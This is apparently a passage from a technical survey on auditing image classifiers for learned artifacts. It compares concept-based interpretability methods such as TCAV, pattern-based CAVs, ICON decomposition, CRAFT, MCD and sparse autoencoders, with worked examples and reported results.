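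On the CelebA hair-colour task, Kroeger and Bindschaedler compared their method, Cluster Paths, with CRAFT, which extracts concepts from a network by factorising its activations. For the class "blond", CRAFT's six most important concepts were highlights in the hair; warm orange, yellow and pink tones; and dark or black backgrounds. Cluster Paths divided many of the same images into one path with warm, earthy backgrounds and another with very light hair against black or white backgrounds. The two paths differed only in the first of the selected layers. The warm path also contained several people labelled "brown hair" whom the network had classified as blond.

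The two methods pointed to similar features but presented them differently. CRAFT marks the pixels of each concept and ranks the concepts by importance. Cluster Paths shows which images the network processes in a similar way, including some that it misclassifies. For the class "bald", CRAFT highlighted yellow walls and dark backgrounds, while one path contained formal portraits of men in suits.

This comparison depends on how the researchers interpreted the pictures, and they had no planted artifact to check which interpretation was right. They did not test whether changing the backgrounds or the suits changed the predictions. Warm light can also make brown hair look blond, and CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent, so the errors on the warm path do not prove that the network relied on the background.

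## Testing for an artifact that has been named

Clusters and prototypes are for auditors who do not know which artifacts to look for. An auditor who already suspects an artifact, such as rulers beside skin lesions, can test for it directly. The test produces a number, so she does not have to interpret groups of pictures.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known test of this kind, Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). They criticized saliency maps partly because users cannot choose which concept a map is about. In TCAV, users define the concept by supplying example images, which can come from outside the training data. The concept need not be one of the model's classes.

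### Linear probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts from the activations in one layer whether an image contains a concept. The auditor runs images with and without rulers through the network and records the activations $\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})$. She then fits a weight vector $\mathbf{h}$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\mathbf{h}^\top\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{x})+b$$

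is positive for images with a ruler and negative for the others. The network's own weights stay as they are. The probe's accuracy on held-out images measures how easily a linear classifier can read the concept from the layer.

High probe accuracy does not show that the later layers use this information. In the earlier example, a probe could detect hair from the hair neuron, although that neuron had no effect on the score for "benign". *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of this problem, including one in which removing a property that a probe could detect often left the model's predictions unchanged.

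The probe also defines a direction in the activation space. Its weight vector $\mathbf{h}$ is perpendicular to the flat boundary where the probe's output is zero, and points towards the images with rulers. Kim and colleagues use this vector as the CAV. They use random pictures as the images without the concept. A small set can be enough. With 30 pictures per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more for the class "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried.

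### From a direction to a score

TCAV measures whether a small step in the direction of the CAV would raise the class score. With $y_k$ as the score of class $k$ and $\mathbf{v}$ as the CAV, scaled to a length of 1, this is the directional derivative

$$S_k(\mathbf{x})=\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\,y_k(\mathbf{x})\cdot\mathbf{v}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\,y_k$, taken over all neurons in the layer, brings in what the probe leaves out, the effect on the prediction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which the derivative is positive:

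$$\text{TCAV}_k=\frac{|\{\mathbf{x}\in X_k:\,S_k(\mathbf{x})>0\}|}{|X_k|}.$$

If the derivative along the ruler CAV is positive for 180 of 200 melanoma images, the score is 0.9. A score near 0.5 means the concept has no consistent effect.

The TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so it does not measure how strongly the model responds. This matters most in the last layer before the output. If the class score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, the gradient is the same for every image, and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. A model that barely responds to rulers then gets the same score as one that depends on them. Kim and colleagues note that one could also use the size of the derivatives.

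Any set of images yields a CAV, even a random one, so TCAV includes a significance test. This involves training the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different random set of images without the concept each time. A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, using a Bonferroni correction to lower the significance threshold for multiple tests. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra", but the test rejected it. The CAVs that passed consistently ranked "striped" highest.

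This test removes CAVs whose effect changes from run to run. However, every run uses the same concept images, so anything else those images have in common can influence all 500 CAVs. If the ruler images also show more hair than the random ones, the result may be highly significant and still be partly due to hair.

Kim and colleagues checked TCAV with planted captions. They wrote the class name on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of captions replaced by random words. To estimate what a network relied on, they measured its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, the networks relied more on the picture than on the caption whatever the share of wrong captions, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the captions in training became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score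 for the picture. These results are encouraging, but they come from only four networks, and the researchers report only two of the three classes.

They also showed saliency maps from these networks to 50 people and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the networks. People correctly identified which mattered more 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, and they were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

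### Why a classifier can point away from the concept

TCAV depends on the CAV pointing in the direction in which the concept changes the activations. A classifier's weight vector may point elsewhere, because the classifier is trained only to separate the two sets of images. In this invented example, neuron 1 responds to both rulers and hair, and neuron 2 responds only to hair.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 − neuron 2 |
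|---|---|---|---|
| No ruler, little hair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| No ruler, much hair | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Ruler, little hair | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ruler, much hair | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Neuron 1 alone cannot separate images with a ruler from images without one, because its activation is 3 both for a hairy image without a ruler and for a less hairy image with one. Subtracting neuron 2's activation cancels the effect of hair, so a good classifier learns the weights (1, −1). But adding a ruler to an image changes only neuron 1, so the true direction of the concept is (1, 0).

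Suppose the model's score for "malignant" depends only on neuron 2 and increases with it. Adding a ruler has no effect on the score, but the derivative along (1, −1) is negative for every image because this direction includes a decrease in neuron 2. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that rulers lower the score for "malignant". The derivative along (1, 0) is correctly zero.

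Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call features such as the hair distractors and propose pattern-based CAVs to avoid their influence. A classifier predicts the concept label $t$ from the activations. Pattern-based CAVs turn this around and predict each neuron's activation from the label, which gives

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{pat}}=\frac{\operatorname{cov}[\mathbf{a},t]}{\sigma_t^2},$$

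where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the label. If the label is just yes or no, this vector points from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it. In the example, the averages are (2, 2) without a ruler and (4, 2) with one. The difference is (2, 0), which is the right direction.

To compare the two kinds of CAV, Pahde and colleagues planted timestamps in skin-lesion images and brightened some X-rays of children's hands. This let them compute the true direction by subtracting an image's activations without the artifact from its activations with it. They did the same for FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds, by exchanging single body parts. Pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets. Classifier-based CAVs were better at separating images with and without the concept, so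 the researchers still suggest them for deciding whether an image contains it.

One version of FunnyBirds has ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a wing or a beak, while the other parts vary at random. An accurate model must use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. Pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested, while classifier-based CAVs fell short of this in two. The test covers only concepts that the model uses, so it can reveal when a method misses a concept the model relies on, but not when a method reports reliance on a concept the model ignores.

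Pattern-based CAVs can also mislead, because they include every average difference between the two sets of images. If both ruler images in the table had a lot of hair, the averages would be (5, 3) with a ruler and (2, 2) without. The CAV would be (3, 1), and the derivative for a model that uses only neuron 2 would be positive. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that rulers count in favour of "malignant".

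### Accurate probes that detect something else

How much do probes depend on such correlated features in practice? Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, examined 148 everyday concepts, including horses, cars and buildings, in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Each standard probe learned from 50 images with the object and 50 without it. The researchers then built a deliberately misdirected probe for each concept, whose direction they call a false-positive CAV:

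1. They trained a standard probe, for example for "horse".
2. They ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as containing one.
3. They trained a new probe to separate these 50 images from other images without horses.
4. They tested both probes on the same held-out images, half of which contained horses.

The new probes were trained without the object, but they detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for a concept were also similar. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room.

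Some of this similarity is expected, since the new probe learned from images that the standard probe selected. The mistaken images may also include animals that look like horses, and a probe trained on them would pick up more than the surroundings. But the result shows that a probe's accuracy is poor evidence of what it detects. An auditor whose ruler probe is 81% accurate cannot assume that it responds to rulers.

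A further test suggests that the surroundings are one cause. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, the accuracy of standard probes fell from 83% to 55%, and that of pattern-based CAVs fell from 80% to 54%. Images with swapped backgrounds look unnatural, which may account for part of the drop.

Probes that learned from outlines of the objects were less accurate on normal images (63%), but their accuracy fell only to 59% on the altered ones. Someone has to draw the outlines, and the method cannot work for artifacts that have none, such as a shift in brightness. More training images made the standard probes more accurate but hardly helped pattern-based CAVs, because these rely on averages. If 99 of 100 horse images show a pasture, the one without it has little influence on the average.

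Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not test artifacts, and a ruler with its regular marks may be easier to isolate than a horse in a field. But artifacts worth testing for usually correlate with a class, which creates another problem. In the 2019 ISIC data, images with rulers are more often melanomas (a correlation of 0.18). A ruler CAV may therefore point partly towards the appearance of melanoma, and a model that diagnoses melanoma correctly will respond to that direction. The auditor then gets a false positive, in which the ruler seems important although the model does not use it.

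Two artifacts that occur together cause the same confusion. Rane and colleagues give an example from the CelebA photographs, where beards and neckties appear almost only on men, and the CAVs for the two point in nearly the same direction.

### Dividing up the variance of a layer

Rane and colleagues attribute these false positives to testing one concept at a time. Their method, Independent Canonical Concept (ICON) decomposition, analyses all the listed concepts together with the outcome, here the diagnosis. For each layer, it estimates how much of the variation in the activations each concept explains after accounting for the others.

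Let $\mathbf{H}$ be a table of activations with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and $\mathbf{C}$ a table with the same rows and a column for each concept and for the outcome. The researchers standardise all columns so that they have the same scale. They then use partial least squares (PLS), which looks for a weighted mix of neurons $\mathbf{u}$ and a weighted mix of concepts $\mathbf{v}$ that vary together as strongly as possible:

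$$\max_{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert=\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert=1}\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{H}\mathbf{u},\,\mathbf{C}\mathbf{v}).$$

PLS subtracts from both tables what this pair of mixes accounts for, then finds the next pair in the remainder. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.

Next, ICON divides the variance in each pair among the original concepts. It ranks them by their squared weights in $\mathbf{v}$ and adds them to a regression in this order, starting with the largest. Each concept receives credit only for the variance that the concepts before it have not already explained. With $\Delta_{ik}$ as the extra variance that concept $k$ explains in pair $i$, its importance is

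$$\operatorname{Imp}(k)=\sum_i\frac{\lVert\boldsymbol{\gamma}_i\rVert^2\,\Delta_{ik}}{\operatorname{Var}(\mathbf{H})}.$$

The factor $\lVert\boldsymbol{\gamma}_i\rVert^2$ converts variance in the mix of neurons into variance in the whole layer. The importances of all concepts and the outcome, plus an unexplained share, add up to 1. An auditor can therefore compare results across layers, which is hard to do with probe accuracies or TCAV scores.

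Suppose a model's melanoma score has a correlation of 0.8 with the diagnosis. Rulers have a correlation of 0.5 with the diagnosis and are related to the score only through the diagnosis. Their correlation with the score is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so a regression on rulers alone would explain 0.4² = 16% of the score's variance. ICON begins with the diagnosis, which explains 0.8² = 64%. Rulers explain no further variance, so their importance is 0, and 36% remains unexplained.

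The same rule can understate a model's real reliance on an artifact. Suppose the model does use rulers, and that the standardised score is 0.5 times the diagnosis plus 0.4 times the ruler label plus unrelated variation. The diagnosis alone explains 49% of the variance and rulers alone 42%. ICON gives the diagnosis its full 49% and rulers only the 12% they add, although the two have similar weights in the score. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that no calculation can determine which concept the shared variance belongs to. They chose a rule that reduces false positives, but it may make an artifact closely tied to the diagnosis seem less important than it is.

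### How ICON compares with other tests

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on simulated images in which they controlled what each concept affected. Only 15 of the 100 concepts influenced the images, so the true importance of the other 85 was zero. They trained 90 networks and compared ICON with seven alternatives: linear probes, classifier-based CAVs, pattern-based CAVs and four standard importance measures from regression analysis. None of the seven was a prototype method, although Dreyer, first author on the PCX paper, also co-wrote the ICON paper.

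Error is the share of total importance that a method assigns to the wrong concepts. The table shows the median error for the last three layers.

| Layer | ICON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Second hidden layer before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON had a clear advantage inside the network but not at the output, where the score is a single number and ordinary regression works well. Correlated concepts explain much of the difference. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a relevant one rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's measured importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 with linear probes but hardly changed with ICON.

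The comparison favours ICON in that the researchers define true importance as a share of the layer's variance, which is also what ICON estimates. Probe accuracies and TCAV scores measure other quantities, so part of their error comes from the difference in scale, as the researchers acknowledge.

Their second experiment used skin-lesion images and is closer to a real audit. They planted a black circle, like the one in the medical PCX audits, in 0% to 90% of the melanoma images and trained a VGG16 network at each of ten planting rates. For comparison, they measured how much each network's balanced accuracy fell when they removed the circles from its test images. The drop grew from 0.2 percentage points at a planting rate of 10% to 7.0 points at 90%.

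They audited all ten networks using a list of nine artifacts and nine diagnoses and the same set of images, in which 10% of the melanomas had a circle. In the logits (class scores), the importance of the circle rose from about 0% to 43% of the variance explained by the 18 listed variables. These variables left about 55% of the total variance in the logits unexplained for the clean network and about 42% for the network trained with a planting rate of 40%.

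Comparing layers helped to distinguish what a network detects from what it uses. The circle was visible in the audit images, so it explained some of the variance in the early layers of even the clean network. This effect disappeared in the clean network's later layers, but in the network trained with a 40% planting rate, the circle remained important through to the logits.

To look for false positives, the researchers then audited the clean network with sets of images in which the correlation between circles and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The importance ICON gave the circle stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while the importance the linear probe gave it rose to as much as 12%. Both kinds of CAV also gave the circle substantial importance.

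A second test added timestamps to images with circles and audited a network that had learned to use the circle but had never seen a timestamp. ICON again stayed below 1%. Pattern-based CAVs gave the timestamp about 9%, and classifier-based CAVs fluctuated between 0.5% and 11%.

These tests assume that a network cannot rely on an artifact absent from its training data. This may not always hold, because Nauta and colleagues' second classifier made more mistakes when they pasted a band-aid beside a lesion, even though none of its training images showed one there. If the circle had a similar effect on the clean network, the circle's true importance would be above zero. But ICON's score was also close to zero when circles and melanoma were only weakly correlated, so any such effect was probably small.

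### An answer with a known error rate

ICON's percentages are estimates and come without a significance test. Rane and colleagues ran no such test in the simulation or on the skin images, but they did in a third experiment, with a network that predicts a person's age from a brain scan. They had a list of 30 suspected concepts, including sex, income and the scanner's settings. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the predictions to age and less than 1% to the other concepts combined. The linear probe ranked employment status, sex and reaction time highest after age.

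To settle the disagreement, the researchers applied a conditional independence test to eight concepts that one method or the other had ranked highly. For each concept, they predicted the network's output from age and the other seven concepts, and predicted the concept from the same variables. If the errors of these two predictions are correlated, the network's output contains information about the concept that age and the other concepts do not account for. The researchers adjusted the significance threshold because they were testing eight concepts.

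The test found such a dependence for the date of the scan, reaction time and how often the person drinks alcohol. These were the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age, although it gave each an importance of at most 0.4%. The test found no such dependence for employment status, sex or household income, which only the probe had placed in its top five.

An auditor who suspects rulers could use the same test to check for them with a stated risk of a false alarm. PCX does not provide such a test. If no prototype shows a ruler, the model may ignore rulers, or the predictions that rely on them may not have formed a separate group, as with the timestamps in the endoscopy Vision Transformer. A significant result from the test still shows only a statistical dependence, and Rane and colleagues recommend further tests of the suspected artifacts that ICON identifies.

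### What the auditor has to supply

Unlike PCX, all these tests need concept labels. In the simulation, ICON's error levelled off at about 250 labelled images, but the artifact must appear often enough among them. Of the 24,536 skin-lesion images that Rane and colleagues used, 184 have a labelled band-aid, so a random sample of 250 would contain about two. The auditor would have to search for more, which is easier once she has a first CAV. She can use it to rank the images, as Pahde and colleagues did for medical artifacts.

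She also needs images in which the artifact and the diagnosis do not always occur together. If every melanoma in her audit images had a ruler and no other lesion did, she could not separate the effect of rulers from that of the disease with either ICON or a conditional independence test.

The hardest requirement to meet is a complete list of candidate concepts. ICON cannot name a concept that is not on the list, and if a missing artifact is correlated with the diagnosis, ICON assigns part of the artifact's share to the diagnosis. The rest goes into the unexplained share, which is meant to warn the auditor that something is missing. But this share also includes listed concepts that the network represents non-linearly, and it can be large even when the model has learned no planted artifact. In the skin-lesion networks, it was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. An auditor who had left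 the black circle off her list would have had to notice an increase above that already high level.

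## Concepts from factorisation and prototypes learned in training

PCX treats each neuron as a concept, but a neuron can have several meanings and an artifact can be spread over several neurons. Some researchers therefore extract concepts from the activations before explaining predictions. Others train a new kind of network that classifies images only by comparing their parts with prototypes.

### Neurons with several meanings

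In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons with several meanings in the penultimate layer of three ResNets. For each neuron, they took the 100 images that activated it most, cropped each image to the part that drove the activation, and divided the crops into two clusters. They then used CLIP, a separately trained vision model, to measure how different the clusters looked. In ResNet-50, a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons had clearly distinct clusters. One neuron responded to dog faces and to text or horizontal lines, another to printed letters and orcas, and another to badgers and to ketchup and mustard on hot dogs. Most neurons seemed to have a single meaning.

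A neuron that responds to both letters and orcas can confuse an auditor. If it ranks first in a prototype for "carton", reference images from the whole dataset will include orcas, and she may dismiss the neuron as noise. Reference images from the class alone would probably show only letters. The neuron can also make the groups harder to separate. In a class of whale photographs, some with captions, it could gain relevance from the animal in one picture and from the caption in another. Its entry in the concept relevance vector would then be high for both pictures, so only other neurons could distinguish them.

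When several neurons share an artifact, it ranks lower in the concept list and has less effect on the grouping. Suppose a watermark accounts for 30% of the relevance in one group of cartons and none in another. If a single neuron encodes it, that neuron has an entry of 0.30 and adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared distance between the groups. If six neurons share it equally, each has an entry of 0.05, so a cardboard neuron with 0.12 would rank above all of them. Together, the six add only 6 × 0.05² = 0.015 to the squared distance. A GMM can partly compensate because it measures distances relative to the spread within each group, but k-means cannot.

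PURE separates the meanings of a neuron by looking at what activates it. For a neuron $k$ with activation $a_k$, it calculates the contribution $q_i$ of each neuron $i$ in the layer below:

$$q_i=a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i}.$$

This is Input×Gradient with the neuron's activation in place of the class score. If letters and orcas activate the neuron through different neurons in the layer below, their lists of contributions should form separate clusters. PURE finds these clusters with k-means and treats each one as a "virtual neuron". For a new image, it computes the image's list of contributions and picks the virtual neuron with the nearest cluster centre.

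When measured with CLIP, the resulting groups of crops were more uniform than those from clustering the layer's activations. Activations reflect everything in the picture, so for a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon, they also varied with whether the image contained a boat or an aeroplane. But visual similarity is an imperfect measure. One neuron seemed to respond to triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP separated the windmills from the dogs, although the network may treat both as the same feature.

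PURE would fit easily into PCX. For each image, all of a neuron's relevance would go to one of its virtual neurons, so no relevance would be lost. However, an image with both an orca and a caption would count towards only one of the neuron's two meanings. PURE also does not combine neurons that share an artifact, and Dreyer and colleagues did not test it on artifacts.

### Activations as a product of two tables

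Concept extraction can address both problems, because a concept can combine several neurons and a neuron can belong to several concepts. The auditor collects the activations of many images, or pieces of images, in a table $\mathbf{A}$ with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. She then looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

$$\mathbf{A}\approx\mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}.$$

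Each row of $\mathbf{W}$ is the direction of a concept, and $\mathbf{U}$ records how much of each concept an image contains. (This follows the usual letters for factorisation. In the earlier formula for PCX, $\mathbf{U}$ held the directions and $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ the amounts.)

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that the common extraction methods all minimise the same error, the sum of the squared differences between $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{U}\mathbf{W}$. They differ in the constraints they impose:

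- K-means allows a single 1 in each row of $\mathbf{U}$ and zeros elsewhere, so each image or piece belongs to exactly one concept.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concept directions to be at right angles to each other.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules out negative numbers in both tables. Concepts can then add up but never cancel out, which tends to produce recognisable parts.
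- A sparse autoencoder computes $\mathbf{U}$ with a small neural network and allows only a few non-zero amounts per image.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) presents the same view and extends it to networks trained to predict named concepts.

Fel and colleagues compared k-means, PCA and NMF on ten ImageNet classes. The table gives their results for the penultimate layer of a ResNet50. Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method is run on a different subset of the images.

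| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of amounts that are zero | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA is mathematically guaranteed to have the smallest error, but its concepts are unstable and every image contains some of each. Because PCA finds directions in which the images vary, it could also miss a watermark that looks the same in every image of a class. Fel and colleagues favour NMF as a compromise. All three methods leave a considerable part of the activations unexplained.

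### Four ways to find concepts and score them

Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, cuts the images of a class into segments of several sizes. It enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty area around it with a uniform colour and clusters the network's activations for the segments with k-means. Each cluster is a concept, and its TCAV score measures its importance. The user therefore gets a test like the one for rulers without collecting pictures of rulers.

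ACE then discards clusters that look like outliers, such as those whose segments all come from one image. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) explains that this step was meant to remove uninteresting concepts, including pieces of background. This is a risk for an auditor, because a piece of background may be the artifact she is looking for. *CRAFT* also warns that the uniform fill colour can bias the explanation.

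CRAFT uses rectangular crops instead, which need no fill colour. It takes crops from all images that the network assigns to a class, including misclassified ones. It then averages each crop's activations over all positions and applies NMF. If a concept is hard to understand, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, which can split the concept into clearer ones.

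To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept $i$ by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations from the altered amounts and records the class score $Y$. It repeats this many times and computes the total Sobol index,

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\!\left[\operatorname{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)},$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The index is the share of the variance in the score that would remain, on average, if all concepts except $i$ were fixed. Suppose the score is $3M_1+M_2$. The two concepts contribute to the variance in the ratio 9 to 1, so their indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the score is the product $M_1M_2$, each concept has an index of 4/7. The two add up to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between them.

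Unlike a TCAV score, the Sobol index reflects the size of a concept's effect. But it has no sign, so it does not show whether the concept raises or lowers the class score. A concept that strongly lowers the score for "malignant" can have the same index as one that strongly raises it.

In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, and the method found the ski pants concept without anyone having to suspect it in advance. Fel and colleagues point out that people often wear ski pants when they shovel snow, so the network had probably learned to associate ski pants with shovels.

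They also tested whether CRAFT helps people understand a model. Participants studied images with the model's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for new images. For a biased classifier of huskies and wolves, participants without explanations were right on 56–66% of the images, depending on the session. Those with ACE reached 69–73%, those with the best saliency map 78–86% and those with CRAFT 91–97%. Participants with CRAFT also scored slightly higher than the others in a task with leaves. CRAFT did not help people understand how a model confused two species of fox. Participants scored 49–57% with CRAFT on that task and 59–62% without explanations.

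Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), a method by Vielhaben and colleagues, drops the assumption that a concept is a single direction. Stickers in different colours may activate a network in several directions, for example, but still be one concept to an auditor. MCD groups the activations into clusters that each lie in a different low-dimensional subspace and applies PCA to each cluster. The result splits an activation vector $\mathbf{a}$ exactly into a part $\mathbf{a}_c$ for each concept and a remainder $\mathbf{a}_\perp$. In the last layer, with class weights $\mathbf{g}$ and a constant $b$, the class score splits in the same way:

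$$y=\sum_c \mathbf{g}^\top\mathbf{a}_c+\mathbf{g}^\top\mathbf{a}_\perp+b.$$

The term $\mathbf{g}^\top\mathbf{a}_c$ is the relevance of concept $c$. The auditor can see how much of the score the concepts don't account for, but not what this remainder represents, because it has no example images.

Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues object in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* that MCD's heatmaps consist of coarse blocks that often do not match real objects. Their version, HU-MCD, outlines objects with the Segment Anything Model and keeps the network from reacting to the area outside each outline. It uses only segments that cover at least 1% of the image. HU-MCD makes the concepts easier to recognise, but a very small mark or a change in brightness may never get its own segment.

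Sparse autoencoders, which have become popular for language models, do not themselves measure how important each concept is. Fel and colleagues showed that any attribution method can do this by treating the concept amounts as its inputs. They proved that Input×Gradient is one of four methods that are optimal in the penultimate layer under three standard measures of faithfulness.

### What PCX would gain and lose

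An auditor could use the same idea to give PCX new axes. If $u_c$ is the amount of concept $c$ in an image and $\mathbf{w}_c$ its direction, Input×Gradient gives the concept a relevance of

$$R_c=u_c\,\mathbf{w}_c^\top\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\,y.$$

These values would replace the neurons' relevances in the vector, and the rest of PCX would stay the same. A watermark that was spread over six neurons could then be a single entry.

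The price is the exact reconstruction that made Dreyer and colleagues choose single neurons for PCX. With $\mathbf{e}=\mathbf{a}-\sum_c u_c\mathbf{w}_c$ as the part of the activations that the concepts miss, the relevances add up to

$$\sum_c R_c=\mathbf{a}^\top\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\,y-\mathbf{e}^\top\nabla_{\mathbf{a}}\,y.$$

The last term is the relevance that the concepts leave out, and it can be large even if $\mathbf{e}$ is small. Suppose three neurons have activations of (2, 2, 1) and weights of (0.5, 0.5, 4) for "carton", and the third responds to a watermark. The class score is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. A factorisation with a single concept in the direction (1, 1, 0) reproduces the first two activations but not the third. The missing part is only a third as long as the activation vector, but it contributed 4 of the 6 points. The auditor would see a prototype that relies entirely on cardboard.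 A factorisation is fitted only to reproduce the activations, so it can drop a weak activation that the class score depends on.

K-means would suit PCX poorly, because an image that belongs to one concept has a vector with a single non-zero entry, which leaves nothing to compare. MCD could keep the total exact if the remainder became an extra entry in the vector. An auditor who saw a prototype with a high remainder would then at least know that something was missing.

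CRAFT normally extracts a separate set of concepts for each class. This works for grouping predictions within a class, but PCX also compares a prediction with the prototypes of other classes, which requires concepts shared across classes. The auditor could run NMF on all classes at once or use a sparse autoencoder, which usually learns one set of concepts for the whole dataset. NMF also needs activations that are never negative, so it can't help with the Vision Transformer whose prototypes failed to show the planted timestamp, because the neurons examined there can have negative activations.

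### Do the concepts account for the output?

In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja asked whether the extracted concepts and their importances are enough to reproduce a model's output. They argue that earlier tests made the methods look better than they are. Some tests rebuilt the activations from the concepts and ran them through the original network, a calculation that no reader of the explanation could follow. Others deleted concepts and measured how far the class score fell, much like the faithfulness test for PCX. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, and it can create activations unlike any that real images produce, so the network's output on them means little.

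Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses only what the explanation shows. For each class $i$, it multiplies the amount $P_{ik}$ of each concept by its importance $\alpha_{ik}$ and adds up the products:

$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}P_{ik}.$$

It then turns these scores into probabilities $\hat p_i$ and compares them with the model's probabilities $p_i$. The error for an image is

$$\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|,$$

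which is 0 if the two agree and at most 1. SURF also reports the average error in the class scores themselves.

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF by taking the network's own class weights as a perfect explanation and randomising it in steps. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862 with random importances and to 0.883 when the concepts were random too. An earlier measure, from the method ICE, did not change with random importances. One of the two versions of ConceptSHAP's measure gave a completely random explanation a better score than the perfect one.

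They then tested seven methods on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the Caltech-101 categories, with five concepts per class. They did not include ACE. ICE applies NMF at each position in the image, ConceptSHAP learns concepts from which an extra network can recover the prediction, and CDISCO uses a method related to PCA. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely the explanation's ranking of the classes matches the model's.

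| Method | Probability error | Same top class (%) | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2 | 0.366 |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7 | 0.149 |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4 | 0.145 |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9 | 0.093 |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6 | 0.068 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3 | 0.005 |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Random explanation | 0.883 | 1.3 | 0.00 |

None of the methods came close to reproducing the model's output. CRAFT's explanations usually gave the right class, but their probabilities were about as far from the model's as those of a random explanation.

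This result is only limited evidence against CRAFT. A Sobol index is a share of variance, and CRAFT does not multiply it by the amount of a concept to predict a score. Random importances produced an error of 0.862 with perfect directions, so a method can find the right concepts and still do badly on this test. SURF also evaluates the explanation on all classes, whereas most of these methods find the concepts of a class using only its own images. Kumar and Ahuja name this mismatch as one cause of the errors, but it should matter less to an auditor who wants to know what the model uses within the class "carton".

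A more serious weakness is that MCD and ICE can account for the whole class score only by including a remainder that they cannot show to the user. Adding concepts steadily improved only MCD and HU-MCD, and their gains levelled off. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated, while the other four methods hardly improved or got worse on at least one measure.

The differences were also large on other tasks. For a network that labels attributes of celebrity faces, MCD's explanations gave the right attributes 96.6% of the time, the sparse autoencoder's 81.9% and CRAFT's 19.6%. For a Vision Transformer that estimates age, the sparse autoencoder's explanations were off by 3.67 years on average and CDISCO's by 32.6 years. CRAFT and ICE could not run on this network because it has negative activations.

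Kumar and Ahuja did not test PCX, and SURF works only in the last layer, where the class score is a weighted sum. The Input×Gradient relevances of single neurons there add up exactly to the class score, apart from the constant bias term. But the sum needs all 2,048 neurons of a ResNet-50, so an auditor who inspects only the most relevant ones gets an incomplete account too.

### Prototypes inside the network

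The extraction methods try to describe a network after training. ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019, instead classifies images by comparing them with examples. The network learns typical image parts for each class, here called learned prototypes, and scores an image by how closely its parts resemble them. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*.

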